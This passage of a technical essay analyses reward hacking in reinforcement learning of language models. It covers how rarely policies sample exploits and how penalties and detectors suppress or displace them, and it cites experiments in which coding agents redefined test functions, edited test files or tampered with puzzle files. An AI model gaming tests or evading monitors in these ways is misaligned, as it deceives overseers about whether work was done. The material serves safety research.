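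But training did not always concentrate on what the base model already preferred. About 13% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. A strategy with a 4% probability has about an even chance of not appearing in 16 samples, so the base model may have already used these strategies, but rarely. Binary search is also much faster on long inputs, and if the two methods differ in how often they succeed, the result for equally rewarded strategies does not apply to them.

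## Whether training ever samples the substitute strategy

A real training run updates the policy using only the rollouts it samples, so the reward for a substitute strategy normally has no effect until a rollout uses it.

If a strategy has probability p in each rollout, the policy first tries it after 1/p rollouts on average. The chance that it appears at least once in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

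The table applies this to a run with 256 rollouts per training step, assuming that each strategy keeps its starting probability.

| Strategy | Probability per rollout | Average wait for the first draw | Chance of a draw within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| X′, run-time overwriting | 0.000999 | 4 steps | almost 100% |
| Y, the unrelated exploit | 0.000001 | 3,900 steps | 23% |
| A strategy that needs five unusual choices of 1% each | 10⁻¹⁰ | 39 million steps | 0.003% |

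The last row assumes that the five choices are independent, but an agent that has already opened the version history, for example, is probably much more likely to copy from it. If the first choice had a probability of 1% but raised the probability of each of the others to 50%, the whole sequence would have a probability of about one in 1,600, and the policy would first try it after about six steps.

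Some published runs draw many more rollouts per step. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions per step, for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts in all. In a run of that size, a strategy as rare as Y would have about an 81% chance of appearing at least once, but the five-choice strategy would have only a 0.016% chance.

One draw is rarely enough for the policy to adopt a strategy. If each draw of Y doubled its probability and nothing else changed it, the waits for successive draws would total about 7,800 steps, or about 43,000 if each draw raised the probability by only 10%. Other updates can lower the probability between draws. In the four-strategy run, X′ fell to about one in 23,000 before it recovered, and at that level 256 rollouts per step would produce it about once every 90 steps.

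### Groups in which every rollout fails

Drawing more rollouts from a task does not help if they all fail. Every reward then equals the group mean, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and the policy gets no information about which failure came closest to working. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from therefore provide the least learning signal.

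If a policy finds a solution with probability w in each rollout, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − w)^G. For groups of eight, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates this probability as 43% if the policy succeeds one time in ten, 92% for one in a hundred, and 98% for one in five hundred.

When a group does contain a single success, the update reinforces it strongly. With rewards of 0 and 1, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. If the agent cannot solve a task honestly, an exploit that passes the tests gets this advantage the first time it appears. If honest work always solves the task, the exploit gets no advantage, because every rollout in the group earns 1. Training should therefore reinforce exploits most on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly.

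*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) describes a small training run in which a model with 8 billion parameters practised physics problems that it almost never solved. Reward raised the model's success rate on a problem only after it had sampled a success on that problem. Yang also supplied the missing physical set-up in five ways. This changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it helped on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did.

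### Objections from incomplete exploration

Some critics conclude that convergence theorems are irrelevant to real agents. An objection from 2022 uses the example of value iteration, an algorithm that estimates the value of every state by repeatedly passing reward back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, then after enough repetitions the algorithm's best policy is to travel there and take it. Most people never do this, because they have never tried the drug and don't intend to. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so a capable agent will not explore that way. According to the objection, the theorems are therefore not even a rough guide to what real agents do.

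The risk of self-destruction matters less for a coding agent that trains in a disposable copy of a repository, because a rollout that deletes everything earns no reward and the next one starts from a fresh copy. No agent can try every possible text, but substitution requires only one exploit that earns more reward than honest work. If the environment contained a thousand exploits, each as rare as Y, the policy would try one of them about every four steps. A rich domain therefore makes substitution more likely in training as well as in planning, although the exploit that training finds first may not be the one a planner would choose.

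Another argument is that a capable agent might deliberately avoid some experiences. Suppose that reward and task completion coincide early in training, and the agent comes to value completing the task. If it later understands its situation and has some control over it, it may avoid cases where it could get reward without completing the task, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Getting reward that way would make it care less about the task. An agent could protect unintended goals in the same way, so this would not necessarily be good for the designers.

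The argument is weaker if reward almost always differs slightly from the task. An agent whose work is scored by people might nearly always do a little better by working out what they will reward, and it could hardly avoid every situation where that is true. Avoidance also has to be very thorough, because a softmax policy gives every strategy some probability. If one rollout in a group tries the exploit and earns more than the others, the update reinforces it regardless of what the agent values.

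The critic who raised the 2022 objection had also argued that an agent early in training would have no particular reason to think about reward. In 2025 the critic conceded that this had overlooked pretraining, which can lead a language model to think about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training on human feedback may then reinforce those thoughts. Pretraining can also introduce exploits. Random characters would almost never form a command that defeats a test suite, but a language model has presumably read about people who tamper with tests, so its starting probability of trying an exploit has to be measured.

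### How far training goes beyond the base policy

The best evidence on what base policies already contain comes from correct solutions to reasoning problems. Researchers usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For a problem that a policy solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If n samples contain c successes, the standard estimate of pass@k is the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include at least one success. Counting exploits as successes would give the coding agent a pass@1,024 of 64% for X′ and 0.1% for Y. Someone who sampled the base policy a thousand times would therefore probably conclude that it could not produce Y.

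*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead on one mathematics benchmark. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Increasing the number of rollouts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better with many attempts.

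A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In one set, the base model had correctly answered 25 very difficult questions, and 24 of them had at least one sound derivation. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the trained model's success rate at every k. If exploits behave like correct solutions, ordinary reinforcement learning will mostly choose among substitutes that the base policy already produces at a measurable rate, while examples from another model could introduce new ones.

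A model can also lose rare solutions during training. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on competition mathematics. On average, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. But pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time yet could often solve within 256 attempts. Zhou calls the combination of higher pass@1 and lower pass@k "pass@k inversion". The size of the loss is uncertain, because the paper reports 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 across all groups.

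Zhou argues that a group of attempts with no success does not directly reward wrong answers, but also does nothing to protect a rare correct answer when updates on other problems change the shared weights. To test this, Zhou applied a KL penalty only to problems on which eight base-model attempts had all failed. This nearly eliminated the loss on rarely solved problems and raised overall pass@256 to 73.0%. Zhou tested only one model family and ran most of the alternative remedies only once. If the same mechanism applies to exploits, updates on other tasks can eliminate a rare exploit before its reward has any effect, and a KL penalty that preserves rare correct answers could also preserve rare exploits.

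*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge* and similar work dispute the view that training only sharpens what the base model can already do, but *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a trade-off. It models training as reweighting strategies that many problems share, and proves that once these strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one in pass@k at large k.

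### Longer training and composed strategies

Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model given prolonged training, called ProRL, could solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not. Yang's later comparison of 20 released models, including the successor ProRL v2, gives reason for caution. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems on which the base model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang then subtracts the reverse cases, in which only the base model succeeds, from the third part.

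That third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. ProRL v2's entire physics gain at the training token limit came from finishing within that limit. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. This evidence concerns one successor model on physics, so it does not refute the 2025 report, but it shows how a model that has learned to write shorter solutions can appear to have learned new ones.

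*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides stronger evidence of new strategies, from a setting where the researchers could check every step. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a string to a single target letter. The reward was 1 for a properly formatted answer ending in the right letter and 0 otherwise. On the harder problems, the ordinary sequence of rule applications did not fit within the 256-token limit, so the network needed shortcuts.

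With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 iterations, it began to combine them, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of going through "bc". By about iteration 12,500, these combined steps outnumbered the single ones.

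This weakens the arithmetic for the five-choice strategy, because the probability of the combination need not stay at 10⁻¹⁰. If the parts earn reward on their own, training can make them common first, and the combination is then no longer rare. In the experiment, 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve with single rules, so the network could learn the shortcuts gradually. A policy can't learn a five-step exploit this way if the first four steps earn no reward.

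The network could also earn the reward through invalid rewrites that happened to end in the right letter. GRPO kept these rare, while a comparison method that imitated successful rollouts produced many of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that GRPO reinforces a step only if it is more common in a group's successes than in its failures, and most invalid rewrites did not meet that condition. But an exploit that reliably passes the tests does meet it, so GRPO would reinforce that exploit.

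Cai and colleagues obtained a larger improvement on ordinary mathematics problems with help from a stronger teacher. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. Because the teacher supplied solutions that the policy would rarely or never have sampled itself, this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone can find them. But it suggests that a few examples of an exploit in the training data could make up for a very low starting probability of sampling that exploit.

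### When an unseen strategy is only rare

Cheng and colleagues found that pass@k could move in either direction. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and drew 1,024 attempts per problem before and after:

| Test set | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@1,024 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 37% → 46% | 100% → 97% |
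| BoxNet, planning how to move boxes | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

The apparent contradiction between the two AIME results depends on very few correct answers. Each test has 30 questions. On AIME 2024, the trained model failed to solve two questions that the base model had solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two questions that the base model had not, one of them only once. Neither change is statistically significant.

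The BoxNet gain is larger, and success rates on individual problems changed greatly. On one problem, another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, went from 0 successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. But its success rate before training could still have been as high as 0.29% (at 95% confidence), so training might have made a rare plan common rather than created a new one.

The same caution applies even more to the 13% of the trained Qwen model's responses that followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 samples, because by the same calculation such a strategy could still have had a probability of up to 17% in the base model. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often the policy uses strategies it already has.

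BoxNet also shows that a strategy can become more likely before training ever samples it. The models trained on mathematics, with no box-moving tasks, so their success at moving boxes rose only because different tasks share the same weights. An exploit could gain probability the same way, and the estimated 3,900-step wait for Y would then be too long. Shared weights can also make a strategy rarer. On one programming problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and code together, every program it wrote ran out of time.

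### An attempt to train reward hacking

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a direct attempt to make models learn exploits. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs the checker uses to compute its expected answers. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the mixture of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts per problem.

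The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this rise overstated the hacking, because the measure also counted honest attempts that were faulty but passed incomplete tests.

A separate experiment suggests that the models' ability to find exploits was not the main obstacle. The researchers fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. EleutherAI speculates that this tendency not to carry exploits over to new problems unprompted also explains the slow learning under reinforcement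 learning. But the comparison comes from models fine-tuned on examples, and the researchers had not yet trained GPT-OSS by reinforcement learning.

Whether training samples an exploit therefore depends on how likely the model is to try it under the training prompts. A model may find an exploit a third of the time on request and still hardly ever try it otherwise. But rarity may not fully explain EleutherAI's result. Even an exploit used once in a thousand attempts would appear within a few steps of 256 rollouts, so the models may have sampled some exploits without learning to use them more widely. The failure also does not extend to every environment, since the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests in a 2025 experiment with a simpler loophole.

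Developers could distinguish between the two explanations by counting each type of exploit in unprompted samples before training starts. This takes relatively few samples for common exploits. If an exploit never appears in 3,000 samples, developers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one in a thousand. To rule out a rate as high as Y's, about one in a million, they would need about three million samples with no cases.

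## When a penalty also suppresses similar strategies

The rate at which a base policy uses an exploit can change before training samples that exploit, and one possible cause is a penalty on a different strategy. For a planner, a penalty changes only the expected reward of the strategies it covers. If designers penalise test-file edits (X), the planner values run-time overwriting (X′) exactly as before. In a network, strategies share weights, so a policy gradient update against X also changes the probability of strategies the network represents as similar to X.

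### How much a similar strategy falls

In the linear model of shared weights, where strategy a has features φ_a and score φ_a · θ, an update against X moves the weights in the direction −φ_X. This lowers the score of X in proportion to φ_X · φ_X, and the score of X′ in proportion to φ_X · φ_X′. The ratio of the two is the similarity

k(X, X′) = (φ_X · φ_X′) / (φ_X · φ_X)

The value of k(X, Y) is 0 if the strategies have no features in common and 1 if their features are identical. It can also exceed 1, as in the earlier three-strategy example, where it was 2 because the exploit Y used twice as many irregular commands as X.

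Suppose training lowers the score (or logit) of X by 7, and k(X, X′) is 0.8. The score of X′ then falls by 5.6. Since probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, relative to strategies whose scores stay the same, X becomes about 1,100 (e^7) times rarer and X′ about 270 (e^5.6) times rarer. In the running example, X′ drops from about one rollout in a thousand to one in 270,000, although training never penalized a rollout of X′.

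Real networks change their features as they learn, but a similar quantity exists for them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for how a small training step on one input changes the output on another. The size of the change depends on the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the gradients of the network's scores for the two inputs. Two strategies are similar in this sense if the same weight changes move both scores. Developers cannot reliably judge this similarity from how alike two commands look.

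In fine-tuning experiments, training on one output also affects similar outputs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One update on a single pair made the preferred response and others with a similar meaning more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. For GRPO with tool use, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves that incorrect rollouts hold down the likelihood of correct ones more strongly when the network represents the two similarly.

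A penalty can therefore also suppress honest work. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO's updates against wrong answers sometimes leave right answers barely more likely, or less likely. A coding agent that learns to avoid editing tests might also stop correcting tests that are wrong.

### How long the delay lasts

X′ is now less likely, but its reward is still 0.95, compared with 0.60 for honest work (S). Training reinforces X′ whenever the policy samples it and it earns that reward. Only rollouts of X lower the probability of X′, so this effect fades as X becomes rare.

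Whether X′ eventually recovers depends on k. Take the three strategies S, X and X′, and suppose that honest work has no features in common with either exploit. The condition that Lin and colleagues added for three strategies then becomes

(φ_S − φ_X) · (φ_X′ − φ_X) = (φ_X · φ_X)(1 − k) > 0

which is true whenever k is below 1. Their ordering condition also holds here, so at k = 0.8 training is certain to reach X′ in the end. At k = 1 or above the guarantee no longer applies, and the substitute may disappear for good, as Y did in the three-strategy example.

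The delay can still be very long. With exact gradients, take-off time is inversely proportional to starting probability, so a 270-fold fall in that probability raises the take-off time from about 1,400 units to about 390,000. Any further updates against X would lengthen the delay.

A run that learns from samples must first produce X′. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained with 512 rollouts per step for 200 steps, or 102,400 in all, while Cheng and colleagues used about 1.6 million. If the score of X has already fallen by 7 when the run starts, and X′ keeps its reduced probability, the expected number of times that X′ appears is as follows:

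| k(X, X′) | Probability of X′ | Uses in 102,400 rollouts | Uses in 1.6 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 33,000 | 3 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 270,000 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.1 | 1.5 |

More generally, a run of N rollouts is likely to end before X′ appears if N · p · e^(−kD) is well below 1, where p is the original probability of X′ and D is the fall in the score of X. At k = 0.8, the shorter run has less than a one-in-three chance of sampling X′. The longer run would probably sample it several times, though a few uses may not be enough for the policy to adopt it. The delay is probably shortest on tasks that the agent cannot solve honestly, where GRPO reinforces a successful exploit most strongly.

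In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well under simulated versions of real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then multiplied the negative terms in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger factors delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of known loopholes that the models eventually found stayed largely flat. The delay came from a change in the reward, so the experiment does not measure k.

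Suppression also affects which substitute the policy is likely to find. Before the penalty, X′ was 999 times as likely as the unrelated exploit Y. If k(X, X′) is 0.8 and k(X, Y) is 0, X′ is only 3.7 times as likely as Y after the penalty. If k(X, X′) were above about 0.987, Y would be more likely. A penalty that generalises to close variants can therefore make the nearest unblocked strategy a worse prediction of what a trained policy will do, even if the policy still ends up with an exploit.

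A KL penalty partly reverses the suppression, because it also penalizes the policy for using X′ less often than the base policy did. With β = 0.04, a 270-fold fall in the use of X′ raises its effective advantage over honest work from 0.35 to about 0.57. But if developers make the suppressed policy the new reference, the KL penalty preserves the suppression. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the next round uses X′ on less than 0.5% of tasks, compared with 55% under the original reference. One more round with an updated reference would bring the combined use of the two exploits to almost 90% of tasks.

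### From one task to another

A penalty can also affect how often the policy uses the same exploit on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem about how preferences among strategies carry over from training tasks x₁, …, xₙ to a new task u:

π_t(z|u) ∝ π₀(z|u) · ∏ᵢ [π_t(z|xᵢ) / π₀(z|xᵢ)]^c(u, xᵢ)

where

c(u, xᵢ) = (φ(u) · φ(xᵢ)) / (φ(xᵢ) · φ(xᵢ))

Here z is a strategy, π₀ is the policy before training and π_t is the policy at time t. The features φ now describe tasks instead of strategies, and c is the overlap between the new task and a training task. The formula raises the change from each training task to the power of that task's overlap, then multiplies the results.

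The proof relies on the fact that each update adds multiples of the training tasks' features to a strategy's weights. Because those features are orthogonal, the total multiple of φ(xᵢ) determines how much the strategy's score on task xᵢ has changed. The score on the new task changes by c times that amount.

Suppose training on one task makes test edits 1,100 times rarer relative to honest work. On a new task with an overlap of 0.8, the edits become about 270 times rarer, and with an overlap of 0.3 they become only about 8 times rarer. At zero overlap, the policy edits tests as often as before. A planner would instead check whether the penalty applies to the new task and go back to editing tests if it doesn't.

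Cheng and colleagues use the theorem to explain why training on some problems helps or harms performance on others. They did not penalize an exploit in training, so applying the theorem to penalties is an inference. But the theorem's step about adding features does not depend on what the reward contains, so suppression should carry over as reinforcement does.

Extending the result from X to X′ requires a further assumption. The theorem gives each strategy its own weights, so an update against X cannot lower the score of X′. If strategies also shared features, and a score depended on the product of task and strategy features, the two effects would multiply. With c and k both at 0.8, a fall of 7 in the score of X would lower the score of X′ on the new task by about 4.5, making X′ about 90 times rarer there.

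### Patches learned from examples

Designers could also try to make the penalty general. Armstrong's example in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then add patches for red, mauve-turquoise and black vases. Armstrong suggests treating the patches as examples from which the robot infers the general rule that it should not break vases.

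He hopes this could go much further. A system might infer from rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people that it should not imprison small children. But he leaves open whether any set of examples would be rich enough, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

Yudkowsky's account of the nearest unblocked strategy, which Armstrong's post takes up, gives a reason to doubt this. People underestimate how much a short description leaves out. "Do X, but not in a weird, low-value way" sounds simple to them because they already know what they value. A system without that knowledge has to infer a very complicated boundary between acceptable and unacceptable strategies from examples, which are unlikely to cover every way a strategy can go wrong. Optimisation can then find one that they don't cover.

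One commenter on Armstrong's post argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so they are more likely to learn "don't break vases" than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule that fits the evidence. For a coding agent, "don't change files in the test folder" is probably simpler than "don't defeat the tests", and it does not cover X′.

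Armstrong's proposal has an advantage over suppression through shared weights because a learned penalty changes the reward itself. Suppose a classifier trained on examples of X also flags X′ with probability q, and the penalty is 1. X′ is then worth 0.95 − q on average, which is less than honest work earns once q exceeds 0.35. Even a fairly poor classifier can thus stop X′ from being the optimal strategy, whereas suppression through shared weights only delays the policy's shift to X′, even at a similarity of k = 0.99.

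Yudkowsky's argument can hold even if learned patches work against most exploits, since a planner needs only one unflagged exploit worth more than 0.60. A policy must also sample that exploit often enough to learn it, so a learned patch with gaps may still work for a run of limited length.

### How broadly penalties have generalised

Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling, using a reward model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. Every five steps, another language model looked for undesirable habits that earned high scores and could write a new penalty. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it rose in the same way until one explicitly covered that opening, so the earlier penalties had not prevented it. This is weak evidence about close variants, because the earlier penalties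 may have concerned quite different habits.

After the penalties, some of the rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. One possible reason is that a habit used in 1% of rollouts appears in only about 15% of groups of 16, so the penalty no longer applies in most groups.

Baldo and colleagues also tested something close to Armstrong's proposal. They built about 15,000 new training pairs, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a listed habit, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. The policy still exploited the retrained reward model. Its quality on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept increasing, and the habits it developed were mostly different from the earlier ones. The new pairs may therefore have discouraged the listed habits, but they did not prevent the policy from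 developing others, which is what Yudkowsky would expect. The researchers tested a single task and trained the policy for only 200 steps.

Patching loopholes one at a time left closer substitutes available. In the simulated regulations, Liu and colleagues turned each successful loophole into a written rule, added it to the model's prompt and gave no reward to plans that broke it. When they extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, the models kept finding loopholes. Later plans for pharmaceutical patents and credit cards used the same underlying exploit but adapted it to the wording of the patches. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, but the policy could read each new rule and avoid its wording without first learning from a penalty. A language model also ran the simulation and judged compliance. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports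 a similar problem with a penalty based on the surface text of code, which stopped working when cheating returned in a different form, while penalties based on the model's internal states kept working.

The broadest generalisation comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained an "auditor" to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal states, and reduced the reward of any response that the auditor found suspicious. They then tested each auditor on kinds of exploit that it had not seen in training:

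| Auditor's training examples | Sycophancy rate | Average response length | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a mistaken user) | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Excessive length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming, such as hard-coded outputs | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |

An auditor trained on sycophancy shortened responses almost as much as one trained on length, but it reduced code gaming far less than one trained on code gaming. This supports Armstrong's hope that a system can learn a restriction wider than its examples, although most code gaming remained when the auditor's examples came from other behaviours. The transfer occurred in the learned penalty, so the result does not show that suppressing one exploit makes a policy less likely to use another.

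Beigi and colleagues found that exploits could rise together in a policy: training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though sycophancy earned no reward. If updates against an exploit spread as widely as updates in its favour, a penalty on test edits could also suppress exploits that a developer would think unrelated, and k(X, Y) would be above zero. Their experiment did not test whether penalising one exploit suppresses others.

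## Experiments that penalised an exploit during training

When designers penalise an exploit and continue training, the policy may give up the exploit, replace it with another, or keep using it in cases that the detector misses.

Researchers cannot distinguish these three outcomes with the detector alone, because it raises alarms less often in all of them. They also need an independent check for the exploit and a measure of how often the policy actually completes the task.

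| Outcome | Detector's alarms | Penalised exploit, checked independently | Reward earned without completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Fall | Falls | Falls |
| Substitution | Fall | Falls | Remains or returns |
| Undetected persistence | Fall | Remains | Remains |

Whether a result counts as substitution or undetected persistence depends on how designers define the exploit. If a policy moves from editing the test file (X) to overwriting the test function (X′), that is substitution if they list the two separately, and undetected persistence if they count both as tampering with tests. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a borderline case, in which a penalty on the detectable variants of an exploit left the policy using the one variant that the monitor missed. On either definition, the policy did what Yudkowsky predicted a planner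 would do, but the environment was small and synthetic, and its designers had left that gap in the monitoring on purpose.

### One loophole in a coding environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda ran a fuller test in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The function run_tests() checked each solution, and the prompt mentioned its name in passing. The model could define its own run_tests(), which then replaced the real one. This is run-time overwriting, the exploit X′ in the running example.

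A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps with 256 rollouts per step, and the researchers ran each condition with three random seeds. They counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, hacks and attempted hacks together made up 0.09% of rollouts, or about one every four steps. This is almost exactly the starting probability of X′ in the running example. Without a countermeasure, every run adopted the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. On 113 new problems that used other names for the test function, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

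The main countermeasure was a penalty of 3 for each detected hack. This cancelled the reward for passing and left the hack with a reward of 0.5, the same as a wrong answer. The alternative was to exclude detected hacks from the update.

| Training condition | Hacking on the test problems |
|---|---|
| No loophole | about 0% |
| Loophole, no countermeasure | about 79% |
| Penalty, accurate labels | about 0% |
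| Discarding, accurate labels | 0.9% |
| Penalty, 90% accurate labels | 15% on average |

When the labels were accurate, the penalty also made the models better at honest coding than models trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it.

Discarding hacks was less effective because it neither rewards nor punishes them. Attempts to overwrite the tests kept becoming more frequent even though every successful hack was excluded from the update. One probable reason is that solutions that passed the real tests but also redefined the test function stayed in the batch and earned full reward.

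### What errors in the labels changed

To imitate an imperfect detector, the researchers flipped some of the accurate labels at random. With 90% accuracy, two of the three penalty runs stayed clean and one took up hacking. In that run, a few hacks escaped the penalty at around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of rollouts were hacks. Nine hacks in ten then earned 0.5 and the tenth earned 3.5, so the average was

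0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5. On problems the model could not solve, hacking still earned more than that on average, so training reinforced it. To prevent this, the penalty λ must satisfy qλ > 3, where q is the share of hacks that the detector catches. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, λ must be above 3.3, and the researchers suggest 4. They also expect a larger penalty to harm honest coding more.

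By the same calculation, a hack earned 1.4 on average when labels were 70% accurate, so those runs should have been more likely to take up hacking. But all three stayed below 20% hacking, although their models learned less about coding. The only penalty run at any accuracy that ended above 20% had 90% accurate labels.

This result is a problem for the convergence argument. In every run with noisy labels, the best policy for the penalised reward would have hacked the problems it could not solve, yet five of the six runs ended with little such hacking. Convergence to the optimum therefore cannot explain their good behaviour. It probably came from the model's low initial rate of hacking and from chance in which hacks escaped the penalty. Most runs in the study ended with a hacking rate either near zero or between 40 and 60%, so a few early rollouts may have decided the outcome.

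Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector protects against hacking. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, labelled only about 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet the penalty based on it held hacking at 0%. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors must have been false alarms, which mainly reduce what the policy learns about the task. A penalty based on this judge still gave some protection. In the runs that ended in hacking, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. The policy may have moved towards hacks they missed, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

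### Whether a substitute could have appeared

In the one experiment that followed a loophole from its natural starting rate, the accurate penalty made the policy stop using it. But the experiment gave the policy little chance to replace the loophole with another strategy.

The models used the loophole in many ways. Some wrote a test function that returned immediately, while others checked only easy cases or printed results without comparing them. The accurate monitor judged rollouts by their outcome, regardless of wording, so it covered all of these. The researchers knew of no other exploit in the environment. A planner with the same options would also have returned to honest work, so the result does not distinguish a planner from a policy that only learns from samples.

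The model might have found an unknown exploit that also got past the real tests, and the researchers would have counted it as a correct solution. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened, but the experiment could not rule it out.

The runs were also probably too short to find rare exploits. A 200-step run produces 51,200 rollouts, so an exploit as rare as Y, at one in a million, has about a 5% chance of appearing at all. At its starting rate, the overwriting hack would have appeared only about 20 times in the 80 to 100 steps before it took over. If the time an exploit needs to take over is inversely proportional to its starting rate, a second exploit ten times rarer than this hack would need 800 to 1,000 steps, several times the length of these runs.

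### Tampering with a puzzle's files

Khalifa and colleagues started from a model that was much more likely to cheat. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 arithmetic solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, earned the reward by tampering. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the fine-tuned model tampered on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely output.

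Penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought tampering below 20%, with larger penalties working better. The true success rate, which had collapsed as tampering spread, recovered and kept rising. On other coding problems, the penalised model also wrote the visible test answers into its solutions less often. As the penalty grew, the share of passing solutions that did this fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. So the penalty did not push the model towards this other exploit, at least on tasks outside its training.

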